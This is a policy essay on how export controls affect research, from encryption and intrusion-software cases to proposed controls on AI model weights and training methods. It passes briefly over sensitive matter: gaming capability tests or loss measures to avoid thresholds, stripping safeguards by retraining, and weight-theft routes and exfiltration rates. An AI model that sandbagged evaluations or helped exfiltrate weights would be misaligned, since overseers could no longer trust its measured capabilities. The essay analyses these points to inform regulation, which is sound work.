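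Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to put some encryption programs on his website. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify them. The Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) records that officials replied about three weeks later that the control list covered four of his five programs. He could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained listed software. The ACLU of Ohio, whose lawyers represented him, adds in its case summary, *Junger v. Daley*, that he worried about admitting foreign students to his class.

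Junger got a prompt and fairly precise answer about his programs, which is what a control list is supposed to provide. It didn't help him much, because he was told he needed permission to post teaching material. His main problem was how broad the entry was. Bernstein also faced vague rules and spent years writing letters to find out what they covered.

It is less clear how many other researchers the controls affected. The Ninth Circuit found "ample evidence" of self-censorship, but the example it quoted came from software vendors, who said they had reason not to criticise the licensing process in public. Bernstein's lawyers submitted statements from people who had got into trouble or censored their work over encryption software. These statements show that the effect was real but not how common it was, because the lawyers chose them to support their case.

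The Commerce Department relaxed the rules again in January 2000, allowing people to post freely available encryption source code if they notified the government. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes a later assessment that there was "little evidence" the controls had achieved their goals.

### The entry on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added an entry to their control list aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. It defined "intrusion software" as software designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and to either extract data or make a program run instructions from outside. The drafters tried to spare researchers by listing the systems for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

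The control on technology for developing intrusion software caused most of the problems. A researcher who finds a security flaw often writes an exploit, a small program that proves the flaw is real, and explains it to the company that has to fix the flaw. If the company is abroad, that explanation could be a controlled export. Sergey Bratus and colleagues argued in 2014 that the definition of intrusion software also described techniques used in defensive tools. When BIS proposed an American version of the controls in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and did not adopt the proposal.

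Japan had already put the entry into force, and HP responded by withdrawing from Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest planned for Tokyo in November 2015. Contestants break into fully updated phones, and the sponsor pays for the exploits and passes the details to the manufacturers. The organiser's announcement, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* (Ruiu, 2015), called the withdrawal the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. HP's manager for threat research told Threatpost that the company withdrew after consulting its lawyers.

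SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that HP had spent more than $1 million researching the rules. HP blamed the "complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses". It therefore seems to have been unsure how Japan would apply the entry, and unable to get licences fast enough for a live contest even if it had been sure.

HP's withdrawal didn't end the contest. Ruiu said it would continue and looked for other sponsors. eWeek's *At Mobile Pwn2Own, $215K Awarded for Android, iPhone Hacks* (2016) reports that the same research programme, by then owned by Trend Micro, was back in Tokyo in October 2016. The Wassenaar members had not yet adopted their exemptions for researchers. HP may have overestimated the risk, or Trend Micro may have had an easier time because its headquarters are in Tokyo.

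Individuals had less money to spend on lawyers. In July 2015 Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University in England, left some exploits out of the published version of his dissertation, citing both the Wassenaar rules and his university's ethics requirements. His case may be the better example of a chilling effect, though the two reasons are hard to separate.

In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". A researcher no longer needs a licence under this entry to explain a flaw to whoever is responsible for fixing it, but may still need one to give the same explanation to a spyware company. The members fixed a list entry by adding a test of purpose, which is usually a feature of end-use controls. The United States adopted its own version in October 2021, with a further exception for many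 cybersecurity exports.

### Five days at the IEEE

Even controls on named users can affect research. In May 2019 Commerce put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List. The IEEE, an engineering society based in New York that publishes many of the field's journals, then told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or handle unpublished papers. They could still submit papers and attend conferences. Zhang Haixia of Peking University resigned from two IEEE editorial boards in protest.

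The IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, about five days after it became public, because Commerce had clarified that the rules did not require it. The regulations already excluded manuscripts that authors intended to publish. The law did not change, so this is a clear case of uncertainty causing a chilling effect. The restriction was short, and there is no sign that it changed what the journals published. But a small laboratory would probably have found it harder to get an answer from Commerce within a week.

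### Professors, students and deemed exports

American researchers often hear about John Reece Roth, a professor emeritus at the University of Tennessee, as a warning. Roth worked on an Air Force project that used plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of drones. He let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with restricted data and took project material on a trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence.

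Roth's case is less relevant to ordinary researchers than its fame suggests. The data came from a military contract that restricted foreign participation, so the fundamental-research exclusion didn't cover it. The university's export-control officer had also warned him. He was convicted under the arms rules, which are stricter than the EAR. When he appealed, the Sixth Circuit held in 2011 that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the munitions list. An academic who makes an honest mistake about a list entry is in a much better position than Roth was, at least under criminal law.

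Universities have worried more about how much the deemed-export rule might cover than about how vague it is. The EAR define "use" technology as information for operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, so information on only one of these usually doesn't count. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended changing "and" to "or". Universities objected that they might then need licences before teaching foreign students to operate ordinary laboratory equipment. BIS dropped the idea in 2006 after receiving hundreds of comments. The change would have extended the rule to much more teaching without making it vaguer.

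The Government Accountability Office visited nine universities and reported in 2020 that officials there thought government guidance was written mainly for industry and didn't deal well with questions such as what counts as fundamental research. It recommended better guidance. Universities can avoid many of these questions by refusing research with publication restrictions. That protects open research, but it may also keep academics away from companies' unpublished models and methods.

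### What the surveys measure

The largest body of evidence concerns scientists of Chinese descent in the United States during the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage and technology theft that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey with data on scientists' institutional affiliations from more than 200 million papers.

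A survey of 1,304 academics between December 2021 and March 2022 found that about a third felt unwelcome in the United States, according to Xinhua (2023). The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports that 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% were avoiding applications for federal grants. Affiliation data showed that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and two thirds of those who left went to China.

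The survey has some weaknesses. Frightened academics may have been more likely to respond, and those who consider moving may not move. Asian American Scholar Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023) also notes that two of the authors chair the data committee of the forum, which campaigns on behalf of such scientists. The affiliation data is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on who answers a questionnaire. But the pandemic, American visa rules and Chinese recruitment could all have contributed to the rise in departures.

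Other researchers have used comparison groups to deal with some of these problems:

- Ruixue Jia and colleagues looked at American life scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. Those who had previously worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially when the comparison took citations into account.
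- Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) studied researchers in China. After the Initiative began, the average quality of publications fell for those with earlier American co-authors.
- Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues (2024) found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American PhD programme between 2016 and 2019. They also estimated that anti-Chinese sentiment had reduced the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%.

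None of these studies isolates the effect of export licensing. Many of the Initiative's cases against academics were about failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding, which doesn't depend on whether a technology is on a control list. Anming Hu, for example, worked at the same university as Roth but was charged with hiding ties to a Chinese university. A judge acquitted him in 2021. Many established academics of Chinese descent are citizens or green card holders, so the deemed-export rule restricts what they may share but not what they may receive.

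The studies are therefore mainly evidence about investigations and political tension. A study could separate these effects from those of licensing by comparing fields, because investigations frighten scientists in every field, while a list entry affects only the fields it covers. Suppose that after a new entry, Chinese nationals' output falls by 9% in the listed field and 6% in similar unlisted fields, while American citizens' output falls by 1% in both. Investigations and political tension would then account for about 5 percentage points of the 9% fall, and the entry for another 3.

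AI controls haven't yet produced the data for such a study. BIS never enforced the entry for model weights, and foreign researchers lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 for less than three weeks. A loss of access that short could interrupt an experiment, but it would hardly show up in publication figures.

### Are weights speech?

Controls that discourage research can also be unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects scientific speech. If publishing code or weights is speech, requiring an export licence first may be a prior restraint, which American courts view with particular suspicion.

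In Bernstein's case, two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held that source code can be speech, because cryptographers use it to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". The foreign audience didn't matter, since the right in question was Bernstein's right to speak. But the court stressed that its holding was narrow. It did not treat all software as expressive, and it did not decide whether object code is speech. The dissenting judge argued that most people want encryption code in order to use it, so exporting it is more like conduct than speech.

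The decision is influential but not binding. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* explains that the Ninth Circuit withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case. The government then loosened the rules, and a trial judge ended the suit in 2003 for lack of standing.

The Sixth Circuit also held in Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code, but it was more sympathetic to regulation. It said national security can outweigh the interest in free exchange, provided the government shows that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". It sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

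In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that these cases don't protect weights, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but even an expert can't read a list of billions of numbers. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand somebody the lock, but that doesn't make the lock speech, since by that reasoning nearly every object would be speech about itself.

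That argument is persuasive for most transfers of weights but weaker for researchers who publish weights so that others can check their results. The Ninth Circuit gave some importance to the ability of other cryptographers to compile and test source code, and weights let other scientists test a claim about a model in much the same way. But those scientists would be running the file, not reading it, so a court could still side with Rozenshtein.

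Other writers base their First Amendment arguments on what models produce. One article in Lawfare calls language models "models of expressive activity" and argues that they have a clear claim to the strongest protection. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on Americans' right to receive information from any source and developers' right to make editorial choices about training data and guardrails. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's answer may be an opinion that neither the user nor anyone at the developer holds, which makes it hard to see as one person communicating with another. It still accepts that some AI laws could violate the First Amendment.

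These arguments about answers support a right to use a model more than a right to hold its weights. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, but notes that most people use models in the cloud and don't need the weights. A ban on access could therefore raise a more serious speech problem than a control on weights, at least for users inside the United States.

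### When a licence becomes a prior restraint

Even if code or weights are speech, the government may sometimes require a licence. The Ninth Circuit objected to a combination of faults: the encryption rules applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and had too few procedural safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests. The court took its safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship:

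1. Any restraint before a decision must last only for a specified, brief period.
2. The speaker must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
3. The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove its case there.

The encryption rules lacked the first two safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline, and applicants couldn't challenge the final decision in court. The judges didn't decide whether the third safeguard applied.

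Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible advice for a government, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system. These protections would also help researchers even if weights turn out not to be speech, because a deadline and a right of appeal would limit how long they face uncertainty.

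Current American practice would do badly by the *Freedman* standard. Some exporters report waiting 300 days or more for a licence, and the Export Control Reform Act rules out the usual way of challenging an agency's decision. An is-informed letter needs no end date, and "unacceptable risk" gives officials about as much discretion as the encryption rules did. A list with published criteria would address the discretion but not the delays. Adding the *Freedman* safeguards would also have a drawback, since the government might have to defend a decision quickly in court using classified evidence.

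Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The government can also try to justify a prior restraint by proving that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. That would be difficult for most models because the damage usually depends on how people later use them.

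### The case for controlling conduct

The government can reduce the problem, as Weinstein and Wolf argued for CSET, by controlling what Americans do rather than what they publish. But when the government and the dissenting judge in Bernstein's case argued that the restricted activity was conduct, the majority replied that sending a scientific text to other scientists is expression even if the text also performs a function. A conduct rule is safer if it depends on the person's intent. The 1996 encryption rules barred Americans from giving technical assistance with the intent to help develop encryption products abroad, and stated that teaching or discussing cryptography did not by itself show such intent.

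A rule like that should have little effect on what researchers publish. It may have more effect on whom they talk to, since a cautious academic could decide not to answer a stranger's detailed questions. Those lost conversations would be even harder to count than unwritten papers.

### Vagueness or breadth?

Vague rules cause most chilling effects in the strict sense, because people who know their work is lawful have less reason to give it up. But broad rules probably do more damage to research overall. The IEEE's confusion ended within days once Commerce answered its question. Junger got his answer within a month but still couldn't post his programs without a licence. The encryption rules and the intrusion-software entry each restricted research for about three or four years before officials narrowed them.

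Breadth and vagueness also make each other worse, because a broad rule puts more researchers near its edge and a vague edge makes them keep further away. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the American framework for reviewing frontier models was still unpublished in October, which left its limits extremely vague. But the framework probably deters few university researchers, because hardly any of them train models of that size.

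## Which design suits model weights?

Model weights look like a good fit for a control list. A weights file has an owner and a size, and it is usually clear whether somebody has copied it to another company's servers. Few developers hold the most capable models, so a list entry would affect few exporters. Nobody can take back a copy, so the decision has to come before the transfer. A catch-all control often comes too late, because it usually doesn't apply while the developer thinks diversion is unlikely.

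Kaplow's comparison of costs seems to point the other way, since developers transfer frontier weights only a few times a year. But that comparison leaves out the harm from a wrong decision. Suppose a list reduces the chance that a transfer ends with a prohibited user by *q*, and that each such outcome does harm *H*. A list is then worth having if

*n*(*s* − *r*) + *nqH* > *R* − *S*

where *R* and *S* are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and *r* and *s* are the costs of applying them to each of *n* transfers. With 20 transfers a year, a *q* of 0.1% and harm of $10 billion, the second term alone is $200 million a year. The figures are invented, but much smaller ones would still pay for a lot of drafting. It is harder to write an entry that describes the right models and goes on doing so.

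### How a compute threshold ages

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why training compute appealed to regulators. For several years, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Officials could see who was acquiring the chips and electricity needed for this, and could use that information to roughly predict how capable the next model would be.

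The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, however. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that it had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The American threshold of 10^26 operations dates from January 2025. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model from that month 23 months later with

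10^26 × 2^(−23/8) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

or somewhere between 4 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25, given the range. The estimate measures only how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of what developers have since gained from post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators use a threshold of 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so the advice isn't obviously self-serving.

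The largest Claude models may still exceed the old threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures include post-training, and Vladimir Nesov replies there that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more. Nesov guesses that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, an equally capable model would take about 10^26 with methods that became available in 2026. If that guess is right, a developer could soon train a model like the one Commerce restricted in June without reaching the threshold.

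Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so nobody outside the laboratories knows how many models exceed 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outsiders have been overestimating training compute, so the true number may be lower. Kumar and Manning expected a moving threshold, set to include any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, to cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year.

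Post-training and distillation weaken the link further. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which learn in post-training to work through a problem before answering. An entry that counts only a distilled model's own training would leave out most of the work that went into it. Officials could also list any model distilled from a listed one, but they would have to rely on the developer's records.

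### Tests and benchmark scores

A government worried about hacking could test models for hacking ability. Developers already run dangerous-capability tests before release, so an exporter would normally have the results in time. But an exporter who wants a low score can put less effort into the test. Officials would also need to test the model without its safeguards, because anyone with the weights can remove them by further training.

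Tests also have an upper limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours. That is enough to show that a model exceeds a threshold of, say, eight hours, but if officials want to raise the threshold beyond the tests' range, they will need harder tasks.

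Thresholds based on a single benchmark become outdated quickly. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A control-list entry set at 85% would have covered only the world's best model in 2023, but many ordinary models by 2025.

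Epoch AI avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from the statistics of exams. A model of ability *θ* should get a share of about

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

of a benchmark right, where *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers fit all these numbers together, so they can add harder benchmarks without starting a new scale. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, they can also score a model from whichever benchmarks it has taken.

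An exporter could use such an index before release. Anthropic already runs its own version on unreleased models, and the strongest of them scored 186.3 in November, against 179.4 for the public Fable 5.2. But the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 points, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The best score has been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so that interval covers about five months of progress. If the threshold were 155, Google couldn't have said with any confidence whether Gemini 3 Pro was above or below it.

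### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. He had in mind limits on how fast laboratories advance, but an export list could use the same number. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss and the perplexity are

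*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N), perplexity = e^*L*

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. According to KIberblick's German news report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures the loss on its own source code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761. If the logarithms are natural and the loss is averaged per token, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1.

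Perplexity is available as soon as pretraining ends, which is ideal timing for an exporter. It also summarises broad ability in one figure and doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered in December with Anthropic's own loss figures and three objections to using loss as a limit. One is that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the comparison, which uses OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

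| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An export entry for models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 go.

The second objection is that developers can game the measure with little sacrifice. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, mentions changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or adding a second training objective. Either can make the loss look worse without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer gives up nothing. By contrast, to get a low index score, a developer has to sell a worse product or lie. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never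 outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

Kaplan also worries that a cap on loss would push laboratories towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. This objection is weaker against an export threshold, because a laboratory whose model exceeds the threshold can still train it and sell access to it, and needs permission only to send the weights abroad.

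Ivanov tried to measure how much the first objection matters. He fitted the index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to two variables, the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity threshold set today would in two years miss models that score about 14 points higher than those it misses now. A compute threshold would probably become outdated even faster.

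Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores are hard to compare between companies because they vary with the training data and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Ivanov's method partly addresses this by correcting for the tokenizer and using only text that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs. BIS could do something similar with its own secret text, but it would still need someone to run the test on the real model. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to give outside evaluators roughly the access that its internal risk teams have. People with that kind of access could check an exporter's numbers.

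For most exports, a sensible entry would use compute as a simple first screen, perhaps at 10^25 operations, and a capability score to decide about the models above it. A start-up with a small model could then stop after one calculation. A capability index would miss a pretrained model that a company exports early and finishes training abroad, but a perplexity measure might catch it.

### When somebody else publishes the weights

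A control on closed weights can delay a foreign user only until an equally capable open model appears. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that such controls also drive customers to Chinese models. The day after the June order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

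The OpenRouter figure shows that many developers find these models good enough for the price, but not that the models match the best closed ones. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, so the order could have affected how it marketed the model but is very unlikely to have prompted Z.ai to build it. Graylin and Rosenwasser are more persuasive about trust. A foreign company that has lost access once has reason to prefer weights it can keep, though a predictable list would worry it less than a sudden letter.

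Open models trail the frontier by some months. Ivanov estimates that they improve by 13.3 index points a year, compared with 16.6 for the best models of any kind. If both trends held, the lag would grow by about two and a half months every year (1 − 13.3/16.6 ≈ 0.2 years). Both trends are uncertain, and one strong open release could erase the difference between them.

The value of a few months' delay depends on the danger. If a model can find serious flaws in common software, a six-month delay gives defenders time to repair many of them before attackers get the same tool. The same delay achieves very little against a weapons programme that is expected to take ten years.

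If the threshold is tied to the best open model, each closed model is controlled only until an open model matches it. If that takes six months and a developer produces a new model every two months, the developer would have about three models on the list at any time.

The American exemption was supposed to work roughly like this, but its wording compared training compute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (January 2025) exempted a closed model if it took fewer operations to train than a model as capable as the best published one would need. Suppose a Chinese company publishes the best open model, trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, and an American company has a weaker closed model that took 1.5 × 10^26. Read literally, the exemption wouldn't cover the American model, because 4 × 10^25 operations are evidently enough to match the open one. It could exempt models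 above 10^26 only once the best open model itself needed more than 10^26.

Comparing index scores directly would avoid this, but two models with the same overall score can differ a lot at hacking. So an exemption should probably not apply to a model that does much better than any open model on a test of the capability officials are worried about.

### Guarding the file

Thieves don't apply for licences, so licensing rules alone won't protect model weights from theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) describes 38 ways to attack a developer and steal its weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. 机器之心 reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to work on weight security. Even a leading developer evidently thinks its protection needs work.

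A licence can still help if it comes with storage conditions. The 2025 rule's exception for companies from partner countries applied only if they stored the weights in a facility that met detailed standards. These included:

- security controls equivalent to those for highly sensitive US government data, with an outside assessment every year;
- dedicated devices for the weights, which no other organisation used;
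- vetting of anyone with unescorted access, and a programme to detect disloyal insiders;
- limits on how much data could leave through each interface.

Under the last condition, the U.S. Department of Commerce required a narrow, reviewed interface wherever data could flow out fast enough to copy the weights in six months or less. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, and six months is about 16 million seconds, so the limit is around 127 kilobytes a second. Over an ordinary 100-megabit connection, a thief could copy the same file in less than two days. But 600 people reading chat answers at once would also use about 127 kilobytes a second, so a busy service can't rely on keeping its total output below the limit and has to make sure that the data leaving is text.

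Export conditions don't apply to copies of model weights that never leave the country. A thief will look for the worst-guarded copy, which may be a domestic one. Storage rules for every copy would need a different law. Still, a developer that has built a secure facility in one country has less excuse for poor security in another.

### One model in a Dutch data centre

Suppose an American developer wants to place a closed model's weights in a Dutch company's data centre near Rotterdam, to serve European customers faster. The model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and is six months ahead of the best open one. The fixed entry in the table covers closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The revised entry covers models that took at least 10^25 and score higher than any open model. BIS updates that score twice a year. Both entries exempt partner-country companies that meet the storage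 conditions.

| Situation | Fixed entry | End-use test alone | Revised entry with end-use backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model as described | No licence or storage conditions | No licence or storage conditions | No licence if storage meets the conditions |
| An older model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and is now weaker than open ones | No licence if storage meets the conditions | No licence or storage conditions | No licence or storage conditions |
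| The data centre doesn't vet its staff | No effect on this model | No effect on this model | Licence needed unless the operator starts vetting them |
| The developer learns that the operator will pass this model to a Chinese missile programme | No effect on this model | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The end-use test burdens the honest developer least, and it is the only one of the two simpler designs that addresses the missile programme. But nothing about the Dutch company is suspicious, so the test gives the developer no reason to check how the data centre protects the file. The fixed entry restricts an old model that nobody needs to steal.

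The revised entry does best in all four situations, provided BIS actually revises it. The agency's record is discouraging, because it takes a long time just to classify a product. A published formula, such as the best open model's score plus a margin, would help because BIS would then only have to update a number.

A missed update would also do less damage with a capability threshold than with a compute threshold. As models improve, an old capability threshold covers too many of them, including some that open models have overtaken, and exporters who have to apply for unnecessary licences will complain. An old compute threshold misses more and more capable models, and the companies that benefit have no reason to mention it.

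## Which design suits training techniques?

A training technique has no fixed form, unlike a weights file. It may be a line of algebra, a table of settings or an engineer's habit, and outsiders see only the models trained with it.

Developers have to choose an architecture, including how many experts a sparse model has and how many of them process each token. They also choose a data mixture, meaning how much code, mathematics and ordinary web text the model trains on, and in what order. For reinforcement learning, they need to decide which tasks to set, how to score the attempts, and how to keep the model from getting high scores without doing the tasks. The rest is practical skill, such as knowing what to do when the loss jumps three weeks into a run on 20,000 chips. Somebody has to decide whether to wait, skip some data or go back to an earlier copy of the model, and a wrong guess can waste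 millions of dollars.

### What the methods are worth

If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, a method that makes training *k* times as efficient is worth

8 × log₂ *k* months

of average progress. Halving the compute is worth eight months, and saving a fifth of it (*k* = 1.25) is worth about two and a half. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in compute had contributed more to better language models than better methods had.

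Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 to particular inventions. Small-scale tests and published estimates explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of what they could explain beyond that came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017, so no export control could have kept it from rivals afterwards. The result also suggests that some leaked methods are less useful to a rival with few chips.

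These figures mostly concern pretraining. Ivanov compared open-weight models and found that about half of the yearly improvement remained when perplexity was held fixed. This suggests that half came from post-training, though some of it may be due to using more compute for post-training.

Rivals can reproduce a method quickly. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its own reinforcement-learning method. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, so the four-month gap may not reflect how long independent discovery takes. This is also only one case, and outsiders would probably never hear of a method that nobody had managed to reproduce.

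### Three techniques and a list entry

Muon is an optimiser, a rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of training data. Keller Jordan and colleagues published it online in late 2024. For each weight matrix *W*, it keeps a running average *M* of recent gradients, the directions in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. If *M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ is the standard decomposition of that matrix, Muon approximates

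*W* ← *W* − *η* *UV*ᵀ

where *η* is the step size. Dropping Σ makes the step equally large in every direction, so a few dominant directions don't take over.

That one line contains most of the method. If Jordan had kept Muon secret, BIS could hardly have described it precisely enough for an exporter to recognise without revealing it. BIS could instead have listed any optimiser that saves, say, 40% of the compute, but the saving depends on who measures it. Moonshot reported in February 2025 that Muon needed only about half the compute of AdamW, the usual choice, and later trained Kimi K2 with a modified version. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tuned the competing optimisers more carefully and found that the advantage of methods like Muon fell from 1.4 times for small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. By the formula above,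 Muon is worth eight months on Moonshot's figure and about one month on Wen and colleagues' lowest figure.

Like other methods that save compute, Muon would fail the "required" test under a compute threshold. Export law doesn't cover it anyway, because Jordan published it.

An unpublished reinforcement-learning recipe is easier to list, because an entry can refer to methods for training models above some capability score without revealing them. The difficulty is deciding which parts of the recipe count as "required". Suppose the threshold is 155 points and a model would score 145 without the recipe. The recipe's three parts add 6, 5 and 2 points, bringing the score to 158. Without the first part the model scores 152, and without the second 153, so both look required. Without the third it scores 156, which is still above the threshold, so that part does not look required.

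A year later, the developer has a better pretrained model that starts at 150. With the recipe it scores 163, and it would still pass 155 with any one of the recipe's three parts removed. On a strict reading, none of the parts is required any more, although the recipe is as useful as before. Officials could reply that the Wassenaar wording, which SIPRI quotes, covers technology for "achieving or exceeding" the controlled level. Either way, the developer would have to retrain the model without each part to measure its contribution, and few would do so at full scale just to classify a document.

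An engineer's memory of what failed is the hardest know-how to list. Often nobody has written it down, and because a failed method isn't responsible for any level of performance, the "required" test excludes it almost by definition. It can still be valuable. Suppose one of ten possible fixes works. A team trying them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average, but only 2.5 if an engineer from another laboratory has ruled out six that fail. At $2 million an attempt, that information saves an average of $6 million.

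Some breaches are also easier to detect than others. An employer may find traces of a copied recipe in its logs, but an engineer can memorise a page of settings, and can remember six failures without needing a file. Some breaches will be unintentional because, as SIPRI notes, some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

### Advising a military laboratory

An end-use control doesn't have to describe the technique. It can cover the unpublished recipe and, in principle, what the engineer passes on from memory. But it doesn't cover Muon, which is published, and it applies only if the exporter knows about the prohibited use or BIS has given notice.

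The controls on US persons fill part of that gap because they restrict support whether or not the technology is public. CSET points to a similar rule in the State Department's arms regulations. Under that rule, Americans need authorisation to help or train foreigners to develop a listed weapon, even if the AI they use isn't controlled.

Suppose a Chinese military laboratory hires an American engineer to fix a failing training run. The table shows what the law probably requires, depending on the laboratory and on whether the engineer uses published methods or secret American ones.

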